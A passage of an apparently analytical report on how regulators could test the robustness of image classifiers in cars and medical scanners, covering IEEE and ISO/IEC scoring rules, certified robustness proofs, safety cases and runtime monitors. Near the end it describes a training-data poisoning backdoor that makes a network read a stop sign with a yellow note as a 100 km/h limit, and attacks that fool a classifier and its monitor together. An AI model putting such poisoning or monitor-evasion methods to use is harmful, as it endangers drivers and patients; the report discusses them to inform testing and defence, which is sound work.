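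The rules handle refusals badly. In IEEE's worked example, the service gives "ball games" a confidence of 60% and "running" 40%. With a threshold of 65%, neither label qualifies, and the standard counts the result as incorrect even though the picture shows a ball game. Software that reads scans and sends unclear cases to a radiologist would lose marks in the same way.

The scoring method does not suit unrecognisable images, and none of the test cases includes one. The tester must label every test image from the service's own list, so the formulas cannot score a meaningless pattern unless that list has an entry for "nothing here". To add such patterns, testers would need a rule that counts a refusal as correct.

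### Two medical studies and one word

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a duty to be robust means little until someone states which aspect of performance must hold steady and under which disturbances. The paper calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and says both depend on the product's use, data and type of model.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a scan reader answers "no tumour" to every image, and 500 of the 10,000 test scans contain a tumour. Its accuracy is 95%. Its average and worst-case robustness are also 95%, because no attack can change its answer. It would pass a general pass mark of 90% on all five IEEE metrics even though it never finds a tumour. A test for scan readers therefore has to report separately how many tumours the product still finds under attack.

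On the second part, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Network | ResNet | Inception V3 |
| Training images | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test images | University of Aachen | The same hospital, and a US collection |
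| Test of robustness | Six attacks, each at three strengths | The move from Chinese to US images |
| Result reported | AUROC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeed | AUROC before and after |

Both studies measure robustness by how much worse the network gets at separating diseased from healthy images, but a network could do well on one test and badly on the other. If two makers each advertised a "robust" product based on such tests, a hospital could not use those claims to choose between them.

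Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. They regard deliberate tampering as a plausible risk in digital pathology, and expect the X-ray reader to struggle mainly with a change of population. This explanation is less convincing, because the two studies reflect what their research teams chose to investigate. A hospital buying either product would want to know about both tampering and new patients. The kidney study also trained and tested its network on images from different sources, so it too involved a change of setting. The comparison is good evidence that the word "robust" doesn't determine which test to use, but it doesn't establish that the two products need different tests. Both could undergo the same two tests, with different thresholds.

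### ISO/IEC's rules for thresholds

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods and sorts them into statistical methods, formal methods based on mathematical proof, and empirical methods such as field trials. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), has the same text. Tamponi and colleagues find it too general to guide manufacturers.

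The third part, on statistical methods, is more demanding. Its December 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), requires an organisation to set a threshold before it assesses its network. The organisation must base the threshold on the task, use, context and good practice, and justify the choice in writing. The draft gives no threshold values. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026.

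For adversarial images, the draft suggests measuring the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under attack at a fixed ε. It also covers ordinary disturbances and requires tests of meaningful combinations, such as fog with low light, whereas IEEE 3129 applies only one corruption per image. The draft includes two more mathematical methods, one of which estimates the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, but advises using their results only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka made a similar distinction for ImageNet, where rankings hold up better than scores.

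Some of the draft's other measures, such as the drop in performance between normal and disturbed conditions, would make poor thresholds on their own. If the largest permitted drop were 8 percentage points, a product that dropped from 98% to 88% would fail, while one that dropped from 70% to 65% would pass, despite being wrong far more often under attack. A threshold on the drop would therefore also need a minimum score.

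Another measure is Shannon entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its confidence in one class:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

The draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. For the stop sign in the introduction, entropy (H) is 0.52 when the classifier labels it correctly and 0.44 after the attack, when the classifier labels it as a speed limit sign. The wrong answer therefore rates as more robust than the right one. The meaningless patterns that AlexNet labels with 99% confidence would rate as even more robust.

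The draft's rule about setting thresholds early also has a gap. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start may define one during development, after measuring the network's baseline performance. It must do so before the formal evaluation, but by then it has a good idea of what its product can achieve.

### What practitioners want from an audit

A test produces a score, while auditors judge whether the score and other evidence support a stated claim about the product. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what every such audit should include, whatever its methods. They searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. They invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate each requirement from 1 to 5, and received 128 usable responses.

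| An audit should | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| use standardised robustness metrics | 82.8% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| adapt the assessment to the product's domain | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| include an independent review | 75.8% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| involve experts early | 81.3% | 13.3% | 5.5% |

Respondents supported both common metrics and adaptation to the product, the combination that defenders of a standard score propose. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore advise standards bodies to define what any robustness claim must include, rather than mandate a single test, metric or threshold. They would require makers to justify the methods and thresholds they choose.

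The survey is weaker support than it appears from the percentages. Respondents rated each requirement on its own, so nobody had to choose between a comparable score and a tailored one. Standardised metrics also drew more disagreement than any other requirement. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, another 41% had one to three years, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Owotogbe and colleagues have not tried the requirements in a real audit, but they did add a 44th in response to respondents' comments, covering models, data and software from outside suppliers. The added requirement matters for a carmaker that buys its camera software from another company and cannot inspect it.

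### When the client chooses the test

One objection to a negotiated test is that a maker can negotiate an easy one. Under IEEE 3129, a maker may test its own service, choose a tiny ε, leave out the attacks that work best and count an answer as correct if the right label is among the top five. The product might then score, say, 97%, while a stricter client might get 40% for the same product, and both results would conform to the standard. Both reports must disclose their settings, but few hospital buyers could tell from a list of attack names which test was harder.

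IEEE has standardised the formulas but not their inputs, which damages the main argument for the standard. Two products with worst-case scores of 80% and 70% may have faced different attacks at different strengths, in which case a reader cannot tell from the scores which product is better.

Defenders can reply that a universal threshold would be arbitrary. A sign reader with 100 classes gets 1% right by guessing, while a scan reader with two classes gets 50%. A change of 8 brightness levels is harmless to a stop sign but may erase a faint tumour. A wrong answer does little harm if a second sensor catches it, but may kill someone if nothing does. The same percentage would mean different things in these cases, and the AI Act allows for such differences by requiring an "appropriate level" of robustness.

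The reply justifies different thresholds for different kinds of product, but not letting each client choose the attacks, since two makers of chest X-ray readers have no good reason to face different tests. For each kind of product, a standards body could fix the list of attacks, the number of queries, several values of ε and the rule for what counts as a correct answer, and require laboratories to publish worst-case scores. Clients could add tests but not remove any. A product that happens to resist the listed attacks can still score better than it should, but a fixed list would at least stop makers from seeking out an easy test.

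### Who could set the threshold

The ISO/IEC draft leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation that assesses the network, which will often be the maker. Makers know their product best, but they profit from a low threshold. For a medical device, a notified body could check the written justification, but without reference values it would have little to compare the justification with.

Tamponi and colleagues would give more of the work to the European standards organisations. General standards would define the terms and principles, and more specific ones would list the disturbances that matter in each field. The organisations would also keep a repository of recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, to which makers could propose additions. A repository can change faster than a standard, which is useful because new attacks appear every year. But makers would supply much of its content,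 and the thresholds could drift towards what existing products achieve.

Customers could also set the pass mark, since IEEE 3129 allows them to request tests. A large hospital group could commission the same test for five competing scan-reading systems and refuse any that stopped detecting more than a set share of tumours under attack. It would bear the consequences of a bad choice, so it has better incentives than the maker. A single clinic or car buyer has neither the money nor the expertise to do this.

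For products that can kill, the strongest candidate to set the threshold is the public authority that already regulates them. UN vehicle rules already set a speed, a gap and a limit for false braking, and the committees that write them could also set a threshold for sign readers. For scan readers, an authority would need radiologists to judge which errors do most harm and engineers to say what is achievable. The authority should publish the threshold and its reasoning before makers submit their products. Each kind of product would then have a fixed pass mark, so this position would differ from the previous one mainly in how many pass marks there are and who has to defend them.

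## The case for mathematical proof instead of test images

Test images can reveal that a classifier fails, but they can't prove that it never will, because a tester can't try every altered image. If a colour photograph has 150,528 values and an attacker can raise or lower each by at most one brightness level, the number of possible images has more than 71,000 digits.

A proof can cover every image within a stated distance of a test photograph. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on formal methods for neural networks, notes that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes formal analysis. A regulator who accepts this argument would ask for a proof, for each test photograph, that the label stays the same for every image within that distance.

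### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes, layer by layer, the range of every number in the network. For example, suppose a network has one input pixel, x, with a brightness of 0.6, and one ReLU unit, which computes h = ReLU(2x − 0.8). The network's output is 3 − 4h. A positive output means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit".

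| Quantity | Range if ε = 0.1 | Range if ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel x | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 2x − 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| h, after the ReLU | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Output 3 − 4h | 0.6 to 2.2 | −1.0 to 3.0 |

When ε is 0.1, the output cannot fall below 0.6, so no permitted change alters the answer. When ε is 0.3, the proof fails because the calculated range of outputs includes negative numbers. In this case the system does have a weakness, since a pixel value of 0.9 gives an output of −1.

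In larger networks, the calculated range can include values that the output never takes. Suppose two units both copy x, and the output is one copy minus the other plus 0.15. The true output is always 0.15. For x between 0.5 and 0.7, a method that treats the copies as independent gets a range of −0.05 to 0.35, so it cannot prove that the output is positive. Better methods track how each number depends on the input, so the copies cancel. They also split the input range. Treating the copies as independent then gives 0.05 to 0.25 both for x between 0.5 and 0.6 and for x between 0.6 and 0.7, which proves that the output is positive.

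This splitting, called branch and bound, can settle any case in principle, but the number of pieces may grow enormously. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that deciding the question exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee without looking inside the network. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top class to at least a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies, and any other class to at most a share p₂. Then no change to the image with a Euclidean length (ℓ2) below R can alter the answer, where

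R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. Suppose a sign reader with σ = 0.5 labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "stop". A tester can be 99.9% confident that the true share of "stop" labels is at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for any other class. The guaranteed radius is σ/2 times the difference between the two Φ⁻¹ values, or 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

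Altering the image shifts all of its noisy copies, and some of them may cross into another class. For the proof, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, of all those consistent with the original votes, would make "stop" lose votes fastest. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even with that classifier, a change of length 0.5 would leave "stop" with 61% of the votes, and its share would not drop to half until the change reached 0.64.

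Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, because the tester estimates the vote shares from a sample. With Cohen and colleagues' settings, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten errors. Bound propagation gives a deterministic guarantee.

The difference could matter to a regulator. In *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020) point out that aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires each input to produce a single response. A maker could reuse the same noise every time to get repeatable answers, but an attacker who knew the noise could then look for an image for which the vote over those noisy copies gives the wrong answer.

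The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, so a carmaker cannot use it for a product that classifies each camera frame once. Smoothing with 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per photograph, while a camera at 30 frames per second allows 0.03. Software that reads medical scans can take longer. Certifying a photograph took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds, so a laboratory could have certified 3,000 photographs in under four days even on 2019 hardware.

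### Networks designed for proof

A maker can instead limit the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change to its input. If the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's by M, no change of ℓ2 length up to M / (L√2) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and M = 0.5, this limit is 0.35. The guarantee is deterministic and takes a single run of the network.

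The formula is of little use for ordinary networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. If each of 20 layers could double a change, L would be about a million and the radius would be negligible. Makers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to produce large margins. Brau and colleagues add that the attention layers in transformers have no finite constant, and that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet.

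### The requirements of ISO/IEC 24029-2

Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, the assessor writes a mathematical model of everything the system can do, states the requirement in mathematical form, and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

The standard recommends assessing classifiers with a stability criterion, which establishes whether a decision holds for every input in a stated domain. The assessor must define the domain, the range of outputs and the expected property. To compare two networks, the assessor must also check that they perform the same task and that the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for both. IEEE 3129 leaves such choices to the client.

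The standard treats formal methods as a complement to other evidence, so it doesn't support the strongest position, that proofs should replace tests. It also distinguishes local properties, which hold for inputs close to one sample image, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties suit a system such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and a known range. Nobody can easily write down which combinations of pixel values make a valid road scene, so proofs about images are mostly local.

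### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change up to the limit alters the label. The bound-propagation results below come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the Lipschitz results from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*.

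| Images | Method | Limit on the change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bound propagation | 2/255 for each value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bound propagation | 8/255 for each value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | ℓ2 length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | ℓ2 length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | ℓ2 length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
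| ImageNet | Lipschitz | ℓ2 length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A change to an image can stay within a limit on each value (ℓ∞) and still exceed a limit on its overall size (ℓ2). Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43, about three times the 36/255 limit.

The main obstacle for Lipschitz networks is now accuracy rather than size. Hu and colleagues used 512 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and two billion for ImageNet, but their best ImageNet network classifies only 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, about the same as AlexNet in 2012. Statistical guarantees reduce accuracy less. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 length of 1, well above the 22.4% that the new deterministic method reaches.

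Newer forms of smoothing remove the noise before classifying. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares such methods on handwritten digits. With σ at 0.25, a pretrained denoiser raised the share of digits certified at a radius of 0.75 from 69.0% to 90.2%. Neither method certified any digits at a radius of 1, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies supports a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95.

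Software for checking existing networks is also improving. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, and the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Many of these problems involved small networks or no images. The largest image network had 138 million parameters, but the two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 each, compared with about 86 million for the standard ViT-B/16.

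Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a failure without a valid example, although the winner did so only once. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real products round their numbers, so an image very close to the boundary between two labels may get a different label on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof. A regulator would need that too, so that it could check the proof with separate software instead of trusting the maker's.

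### Images far from the test set

A local proof covers only images within a set distance of a given photograph. One traffic-sign network in the 2026 competition classified 96.5% of German signs correctly but only 81.5% of Chinese ones, and proofs around German photographs would not have revealed the difference. They also would not rule out errors on unrecognisable images, which lie far from any photograph.

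Lipschitz networks offer a partial solution, since they can compute for every new image a radius within which no change alters the label. If a frame from a car's camera has a radius of 0.5, an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot have altered its label. The car could treat frames with radii below 0.3 as doubtful. But Brau and colleagues stress that a certified label is stable and may still be wrong. A scan reader that finds a tumour in a meaningless pattern may have a large certified radius around that pattern.

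A classifier should have low confidence on meaningless patterns, and this can also be proved. If bound propagation shows that no two of a classifier's ten class scores can differ by more than 0.5 anywhere in a region, softmax cannot give any class more than 15.5% there. A maker could extend this guarantee to everything far from the training data by using scores that fade to zero with distance from stored examples. The radial basis function network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested works roughly this way, but it classified ordinary digits poorly. Distance between pixel values is also a crude measure of familiarity, because a night photograph of a sign can be further from the daytime photograph than a meaningless pattern is.

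### Rain, glare and stickers

Glare can exceed certified limits, just as it can exceed the limits set for attacks. An ℓ2 limit of 1 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by about 8 brightness levels each. Changing the same values by 100 levels each would require a limit of more than 12.

Supporters reply that a proof can describe the disturbance directly. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that a photograph of a car keeps its label under any rotation within 5 degrees. The tester works out the range of each pixel as the angle varies, then uses bound propagation to try to show that the label cannot change within those ranges. The method is sound but hard to scale. A benchmark for indoor robots in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees either way. At that step size, covering 5 degrees in each direction would take about 20,000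 proofs per image.

Rain and fog are harder still because no simple formula describes them. One competition benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and requires a proof over a range of that network's settings. A similar generator could generate images of rain, but the proof would cover only rain as the generator renders it.

Proof is more promising against stickers. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites certified defences against patches as well as against image transformations. One way to get such a guarantee is to classify an image many times, each time from a narrow strip, and count the votes. Suppose a picture is 200 pixels wide and the classifier uses 200 overlapping vertical strips, each 11 pixels wide, with strips at the right edge continuing from the left. A sticker 20 pixels wide can touch at most 30 strips. If it changed all 30 votes from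 "stop" to "speed limit", the lead for "stop" would shrink by 60. If a sign gets 130 votes for "stop" and 60 for "speed limit", the lead is 70, so no sticker of that width can change the answer, whatever its colours or position. However, the classifier must recognise signs from strips, which will lower its accuracy on clean pictures.

Object detection requires proof of a different property. In the competition's detection benchmark, a case counts as proved if at least one box still identifies the object. Such a proof rules out missing a pedestrian, but the system could still detect one who isn't there.

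### A certified radius as a pass mark

ISO/IEC lets an assessor determine either whether a variation stays under a threshold or how large the stable domain is. For the one-pixel network above, the size of the stable domain is 0.175, since the output stays positive until x reaches 0.775.

A regulator could turn this into a score. The laboratory would find the largest radius it can prove for each test photograph, counting it as zero if the label is wrong, and report the radius that 90% of the photographs reach. A rule might require a score of at least 0.5. For scan readers, the laboratory would have to score scans with tumours separately, because a program that always answers "no tumour" has an unlimited radius on healthy scans. The standard would need no list of attacks, and a new attack could not overturn a valid pass. If two laboratories proved different radii for the same image, both proofs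 would hold and the larger radius would count.

Unlike the errors of an attack, errors in this test run against the manufacturer, because a proof method can fail on an image that is in fact safe. The competition report shows how much this could matter. Its authors gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image on two CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 2/255:

| Network | Certified | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds | Possible range of the true score |
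|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

If the pass mark were 70%, nobody could tell whether either network should pass, or which was better. If the regulator counted unresolved images as failures, manufacturers would have a reason to choose networks whose properties are easy to prove.

The proof also covers only the photographs in the sample. Even if a product had a sufficient radius on all 3,000 of them, the radius could still be too small on up to one in 1,000 new photographs, by the rule of three.

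Requiring a larger radius can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. When Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-parameter network for an ℓ2 radius of 1 instead of 36/255, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. A regulator that did the same for a sign reader would protect drivers from rare attacks but accept more mistakes on every journey. Any rule that sets a minimum radius therefore needs to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images too.

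## The case for judging the whole product

Attacks, standard scores and proofs all examine the classifier on its own, but a wrong label harms nobody until a car or a doctor acts on it. Many safety engineers would therefore judge the complete product, much as the braking tests with steel plates judge a complete car. In their view, a classifier's error matters only if nothing later catches it. Software that tracks objects across frames may correct the error, as may a second sensor, a monitoring program or the clinician who reads the scan. The reasoning fits in one line:

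dangerous failures = classifier errors × share that nothing catches

Suppose detector A makes ten potentially dangerous errors in 1,000 hours, and the rest of the car catches 99.9% of them. That car would fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Detector B makes two such errors in 1,000 hours, but the rest of its car catches 90% of them, so that car would fail dangerously once in 5,000 hours. B would do better in a test of the detectors alone, but its car would fail dangerously 20 times as often.

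### How an error becomes an accident

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a failure from its cause to its effect. Suppose a training set contains few wheelchair users. The trained model detects them poorly, a weakness that Burton calls an insufficiency. The weakness leads to a failure only under a triggering condition, such as a wheelchair user crossing the road at dusk. The model misses the person, later checks fail to correct the error, and the car does not brake.

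An adversarial image is a triggering condition that somebody has searched for, so it does not show how often the road will supply one or whether the rest of the car would stop the error. Burton therefore treats robustness to attack as one kind of evidence among several:

| Kind of evidence | Example for pedestrian detection |
|---|---|
| Measured failure rate of the whole perception system | Share of pedestrians missed in representative driving |
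| Properties of the model | How errors cluster, and how small a change hides a person |
| Measures during operation | Share of the model's misses that radar catches |
| Measures during design | More varied training images, or training on adversarial images |

According to Burton, one kind of evidence is usually not enough, because developers can never test every possible input. They have to infer the real failure rate from the evidence, and Burton wants this "leap of faith" to be as small as possible. Anyone who cites an attack result must also show that the measured property correlates with the dangerous failures that remain.

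Burton lists unreliable confidence as a separate weakness and suggests temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant so that confidence better matches accuracy. This is a weak remedy for unrecognisable images, because Hein and colleagues proved that confidence grows for images far from the training data, and temperature scaling only slows that growth.

### One branch of a safety case

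The nuclear, rail and medical industries already use safety cases, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes. Developers build one by starting from a hazard and stating a claim that, if true, would make the hazard acceptably unlikely. They split the claim into smaller ones until a test or analysis can support each, and record the doubts that remain.

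Take the hazard that a car hits a pedestrian because its camera system misses them. The claim might be that, at up to 50 km/h, the car detects every pedestrian in its path early enough to stop. With braking at 7 metres per second squared and half a second of processing, it needs about 21 metres. If the camera can first make out a pedestrian at 50 metres, the system has about two seconds, or 60 frames, in which to react. An invented branch could look like this:

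| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in 95% of frames | 20,000 labelled frames from roads where the car will be on sale | The frames may include too few wheelchair users or too little snow |
| It rarely misses the same person ten times in a row | Lengths of runs of missed frames in recorded video | Unusual clothing could hide someone in every frame |
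| Small changes to the image do not hide people | Adversarial attacks, noise and blur | A stronger attack might succeed |
| Radar triggers braking when the camera misses someone | Track tests with the camera's detections switched off | Heavy rain may impair both sensors |

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss 30% of pedestrians in single frames. This refutes the claim that the detector withstands small image changes, but does not show whether the car is safe. The developers would check whether one change can hide a person in frame after frame, and whether the radar still makes the car brake. If the radar does so reliably, they can rely on it and withdraw the claim about the detector. Otherwise they have to retrain the detector, lower the car's permitted speed or give up the claim that the car is safe.

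Published lists of known weaknesses help developers avoid leaving one out. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, give nine. Unrecognisable images exploit unreliable confidence, and adversarial images exploit what the list calls brittleness. The other seven are:

- data that do not match the real world
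- changes in the world over time
- behaviour that nobody can explain
- unknown behaviour in rare, critical situations
- test data too similar to training data
- poor labels
- metrics that ignore safety

A product could therefore pass a test on both kinds of image even if its maker had not addressed most of the list. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Under the usual metrics, this counts the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. An attack success rate has the same flaw unless the tester gives more weight to people the car could hit.

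### What the vehicle standards require

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken chip or a programming error. A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no such fault. ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Burton explains that ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a maximum collision rate, and validation targets, the test results a maker will use to argue that the product meets the criterion. Developers can then divide these among subsystems such as perception.

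ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a stop-sign detector. The analysis starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for the frame rate, the braking distance and how the car combines successive frames. One resulting requirement is that the detector find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.

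A requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames allows two very different products. One misses signs in scattered frames, and if the misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. The other misses the same one sign in 20 in every frame, so a vehicle using it will drive through stop signs. A sticker that fools the detector from every distance and angle causes the second kind of failure, so tests for such attacks should use sequences of frames instead of single pictures.

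According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component, as well as tests of the integrated system. If the component misses a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the team building the surrounding system. If a detector fails on altered signs, for example, that team must deal with the failure and might use map data to do so. Hawkins's simplified list of test conditions covers rain, fog, glare, darkness and obscured or damaged signs, but not deliberate attacks.

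UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is even less prescriptive. It lists topics that a safety case must address, but UL's *Intent and key principles* states that it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Its scope includes operation with misleading sensor data, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. The American standards institute ANSI adds that the standard has a general requirement for a security plan but excludes most details of information security. A maker therefore has to consider signs that mislead the camera, but chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough.

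### Risk management for medical devices

Makers of medical devices manage the risks of their products under ISO 14971, an international standard. They identify hazards, estimate how severe and how probable each harm is, and compare the risk with criteria they set themselves. To reduce a risk, they must first try a safer design, then protective measures, and only then warnings or training. They also weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keep collecting data after the device is on sale.

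An accompanying method splits the probability of harm into two factors:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose a scan-reading system misses 2% of tumours and the radiologist also misses a tenth of those. P₁ is then 0.2%. If the delayed diagnosis harms half of these patients, P₂ is 50%, and one in 1,000 patients with a tumour is harmed.

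An attack that makes the software miss 80% of tumours would raise P₁ to 8%, but only for scans that somebody has altered. To include the attack in the calculation, the maker would need to know how often scans are altered, and few hospitals could supply a figure. It may be easier to add a digital signature, which reveals any change to the file after it leaves the scanner. The signature would not help with noise from the scanner itself, so the maker would still need to test for that.

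### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a product while it operates and triggers a safe reaction when something seems wrong. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues groups monitors by what they examine. Some check the camera image for water drops or strange lighting, and others check the network for unusual internal activity. A third group checks the output for problems such as an object that flickers in and out of successive frames. Monitors can also compare the output with data from another sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A lidar can confirm that something is standing at the roadside but cannot check what a sign says.

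Monitors can work well on a narrow task. In one experiment that the survey describes, four monitors together prevented every case in which a neural network would have steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway. But when Ferreira and others compared several published methods in an earlier study, some performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. Adversarial images are also likely to fool general-purpose monitors, according to the survey.

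A product that detects an error must then respond safely, but most research covers only how to raise an alarm. A car can hand control to the driver, who may not react in time, or brake hard, which is dangerous on a motorway. The survey recommends running the same scenarios with and without the error monitor to count the accidents it prevents and its needless interventions.

To certify a perception system and its monitor, somebody must establish how perception errors affect the safety of the whole product. Ferreira and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, which is their most important finding for regulators. The share of errors that nothing catches, in the formula at the start of this section, is therefore often a guess. This weakens the case for judging the whole product, but it also weakens the alternatives, because a pass mark for the classifier alone depends on the same unknown.

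### Does IEC 61508 require each component to pass alone?

Meyers and colleagues read IEC 61508 as requiring each component to pass on its own. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) likewise assigns the classifier its own maximum failure rate, on the grounds that if a car is allowed to fail only once in a billion images, a classifier that fails once in 100 million is unusable.

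IEC 61508 does not support this reading, because its integrity levels apply to safety functions, as *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) confirms. The definitions in Part 4 state explicitly that an integrity level is not a property of a component. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) similarly applies the failure limits to the entire electronic system, not to one chip.

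Components still need their own targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) draws a fault tree for an alert that depends on a sign classifier. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. The paper assigns the classifier a share of the failures allowed for the alert. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes deriving a component's required performance from its assigned integrity level.

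These failure-rate targets depend on the rest of the product. If a braking function is allowed one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and an independent radar check catches 99% of the camera's dangerous errors, the camera's software is allowed one such error in 100,000 hours. Without the radar, the software would be allowed only one in ten million hours. IEC 61508 also lets engineers give two elements together more credit than either alone, but only if they are sufficiently independent.

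### When layers fail together

It is hard to make sensors fail independently. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100,000. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in heavy rain that also blinds the radar, they both miss the same pedestrian about one time in 9,200. That is nearly 11 times as often, although neither sensor's own miss rate has changed.

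Attackers can create such shared failures on purpose. Borji's altered images fooled a classifier and its detector together once the search for those images took account of both. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describe another route in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. An attacker adds a few manipulated pictures to the training set, and the trained network then classifies any stop sign with a yellow note on it as a 100 km/h limit. The network behaves normally on ordinary test images, and a monitor trained on the same pictures could learn the same mistake.

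Berghoff and colleagues conclude that makers should combine several defences, because adaptive attackers may get past any single published one. Their advice includes protecting the training data and the surrounding computer systems, which no image test examines. A safety case can take account of all these defences, but it should multiply their failure rates only if tests support treating them as independent. A laboratory could attack the camera and its monitor together, then check whether the car still brakes.

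### Arguments written to order

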